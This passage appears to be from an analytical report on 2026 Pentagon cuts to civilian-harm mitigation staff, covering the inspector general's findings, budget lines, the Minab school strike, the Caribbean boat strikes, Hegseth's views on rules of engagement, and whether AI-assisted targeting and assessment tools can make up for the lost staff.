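The figures for the center of excellence and Central Command come from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which describes an unreleased Pentagon report. CIVIC counts seven people at the center of excellence, probably because two of the nine were in uniform.

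The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Advocates said the report found that the Pentagon was breaking the law, which is a stronger claim than the report's wording. The Pentagon's former chief of civilian harm assessments called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

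Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was complying because it had appointed the senior civilian official the law requires and the center of excellence still had full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General rejected that defense because the laws also assign duties to the official and the center. The official has to oversee compliance with the policy, for example, and the center has nine statutory purposes, three of which depended on the abandoned database. The inspector general has the better argument, since an office with a few employees can still be unable to do its job.

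### Whether the 2027 request provides any money

In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that carrying out the plan would cost $72.8 million. It cut the program in its 2026 request, but Congress provided $11.6 million under the label "conflict operations analysis", according to information CIVIC obtained. The 2027 request "appears to have fully zeroed out" dedicated funding, according to CIVIC, and Klippenstein also read it that way. Rep. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders in May that the program was "completely defunded", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

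The public summary tables are not detailed enough to confirm this. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit O-1* (2026) requests $382.6 billion in discretionary money for operation and maintenance, and the $11.6 million from 2026 would be about 0.003 percent of that. None of SOCOM's eight budget lines mentions civilian harm, but an amount that small could be included in one of them or in the budget of the Army, which hosts the center of excellence.

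The claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The best place to check it would be the detailed justification books of the Army and the combatant commands. Even without dedicated funding, a command could pay an adviser from its general budget, and the stopgap law would normally continue funding at the 2026 rate for a time. But CIVIC could not establish whether the Pentagon had spent even the 2026 money on protecting civilians.

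### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. Amnesty International USA reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Common Dreams reports that 155 children and staff died, and The Intercept reports more than 150 dead, most of them children. Amnesty investigated the attack, but neither news outlet names the source of its count.

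Amnesty concluded that the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, a guided missile that only American forces used in this war. Guided weapons also hit 12 buildings in the neighboring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. The school was once part of that compound but had been separate since at least 2016. The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had blamed outdated data.

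Amnesty called the strike a serious breach of the duty to take precautions. This is a strong argument, because the school was a fixed building and journalists established soon after the attack that it was no longer part of the compound. A military with its own satellites could have done the same beforehand. An intelligence failure is not always a breach, but the Pentagon would have to explain why checking such an old entry was not feasible.

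No public evidence shows that AI selected the school or recommended attacking it. Adm. Cooper confirmed on March 11 that his forces were using AI to process large amounts of data, so AI may have played a role. AI could have passed an obsolete database entry along faster, or it could have caught the mistake by comparing the entry with recent images.

Afterward, Central Command had little capacity left to investigate. At a Senate hearing in May, Cooper said his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals. Five days later, he told the House Armed Services Committee that he and his team had spent the weekend checking the reports, and that only the Minab strike matched an American attack. The command had one civilian harm specialist, so a weekend was very little time for such a review. Cooper also reported only one active investigation of civilian casualties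 after 13,629 munitions had been used, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran.

### The boat strikes

Since September 2, 2025, American forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the administration says were carrying drugs. Amnesty counted nearly 200 deaths by early June 2026, and The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reported more than 220 by August. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists" but has published no proof. A senior officer told Congress in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking.

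The legality of the campaign depends first on whether the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Administration officials say it is. Amnesty disagrees and calls the strikes extrajudicial killings, because carrying drugs does not pose an imminent threat to life and the Coast Guard regularly stops and boards such boats. Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed that the United States could have intercepted the first boat, an admission that makes the attack very hard to defend under the human rights rule.

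Even if there were an armed conflict, the military would have to show that the people on each boat were fighters, and a hired boatman's cargo does not make him one. The White House confirmed in December 2025 that during the September 2 attack, Adm. Bradley, who then led JSOC, ordered a second strike on the boat. Lawmakers who watched the video said the second strike killed two survivors. The law of armed conflict protects shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting, whatever they were doing before.

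Two government officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon's unreleased report on civilian casualties in 2025 lists no civilian deaths from the boat strikes. The same report lists 153 civilians killed in the spring 2025 air campaign in Yemen, where the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitoring group, counted at least 238. Unlike the disagreement over the Yemen count, the disagreement over the boat strikes is about whether the dead were civilians. If the military classifies everyone on a boat as a combatant, it will never record a civilian death from these strikes.

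There is no public evidence that AI chose the boats either. If SAWC joins the campaign, its drones may find more boats without establishing who is aboard. On May 11, 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command selects and attacks its targets.

### Hegseth's case against restrictive rules

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders about when, where and against whom troops may use force. They combine legal limits with political choices and the needs of a mission. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Hegseth said restrictive rules had made fighting harder when he served. In September 2025, he told generals and admirals he would end "stupid rules of engagement" and give troops "common sense, maximum lethality and authority". He repeated the phrase "stupid rules of engagement" on March 2, 2026, two days after the Minab strike.

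There is a reasonable policy argument for loosening limits on strikes. In 2013 President Obama required near certainty that strikes outside active war zones would not hurt civilians, although the law of armed conflict permits some harm if it is not excessive. Such a rule can let a dangerous man escape. A soldier who has to ask a distant headquarters for permission may also lose the chance to stop an attack. Trump and Hegseth can lawfully loosen restrictions that are stricter than the law requires, and in 2025 Hegseth gave commanders in Africa more freedom to order air strikes.

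But Hegseth also objects to the law itself. In his 2024 book *The War on Warriors*, he asked whether the United States should follow the Geneva Conventions and whether it would do better to fight by "our own rules". Wes Bryant, who called in thousands of air strikes as a special operations airman and later led the Pentagon's civilian harm assessments, told The Intercept that Hegseth confuses law with policy. In Bryant's view, neither military lawyers nor the law of armed conflict imposed the restrictions Hegseth complains about. If Bryant is right, Hegseth's removal of the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force would not address his complaint.

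Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the dismissals and the abolition of civilian environment teams weakened the military's ability to comply with the laws of war. Many officers say protecting civilians does not conflict with fighting. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspector general that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions, increases local resistance and can prolong a war. Jim Mattis, a retired Marine general, wrote as defense secretary in 2018 that greater lethality required a more disciplined force.

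The record of Trump's first term gives the critics some support. After he relaxed the targeting rules, attacks in Somalia tripled and counts of civilian casualties rose across several war zones. However, more attacks would cause more deaths even if each one were as careful as before. Isolating the effect of the looser rules would require comparing deaths per strike in similar conditions.

### Whether better sensing can replace the staff

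In August 2024 Christopher Maier, then the assistant secretary who oversaw SOCOM, told reporters that AI might make war safer for civilians. He was thinking of a war with a country such as China, in which the military might make thousands of strikes in an hour, too many for any staff to assess the danger to civilians from each by hand. SOFX's *U.S. Special Operations Explore AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm in Future Conflicts* (2024) presents this use of AI as an interest of the command, although Maier was a Pentagon civilian, not its commander.

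The center of excellence pursued this idea as it shrank. It helped develop a tool in Maven that gives commanders a fuller picture of the civilians in an area, and a defense official said the tool provided better protection. It also built a prototype AI assistant that cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. If that gain held in real operations, one person could produce as many of these assessments as about 33 people could before, so Central Command's remaining specialist could produce more than three times as many as the original team of ten.

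This is the best argument that technology can make up for the cuts, but the assistant does only part of the work, which is analyzing where civilians are before a strike. The reported result also measures speed rather than how often the assistant overlooked an occupied house. Unless someone keeps its data current, the assistant will produce obsolete entries like the one suspected in Minab, but much faster.

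More sensors would probably have made little difference in Minab, because satellite images already showed that the school was separate. Software that compared those images with the target list could have raised an alert. An officer would then have needed time to read it and the authority to stop the attack.

Sensors are less useful after a strike. Drone video can show a collapsed building but often not who was inside, so investigators need hospital records, witnesses and reports from local groups. Families also need someone to answer them. Luul Dahir Mohamed's relatives tried for more than six years to contact the American government, including through an online portal, and received no response. When Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, it learned that Southern Command had no way to receive such reports. The Pentagon referred Airwars to the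 center of excellence, which by then had nine employees.

The Pentagon also cut some technology that might have helped those who remained. The abandoned database would have let a command compare its strikes with outside reports and look for repeated mistakes. Developers of targeting software could have used the same records to learn when their programs misidentified people. Even a good system for detecting civilians would be hard to evaluate in combat without reliable records.

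Staff alone do not guarantee restraint. Central Command's team was still at work when the Yemen campaign began in March 2025. By Airwars' count, the campaign killed at least 224 civilians in 52 days, about as many as American attacks had killed there in the previous 23 years. The toll might have been higher without the team, but commanders evidently could proceed with very harmful strikes while advisers were in place.

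One defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined the center of excellence even if it had been fully staffed. Defense officials said its remaining employees were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. Better sensors or faster software could not help them investigate such incidents without permission.
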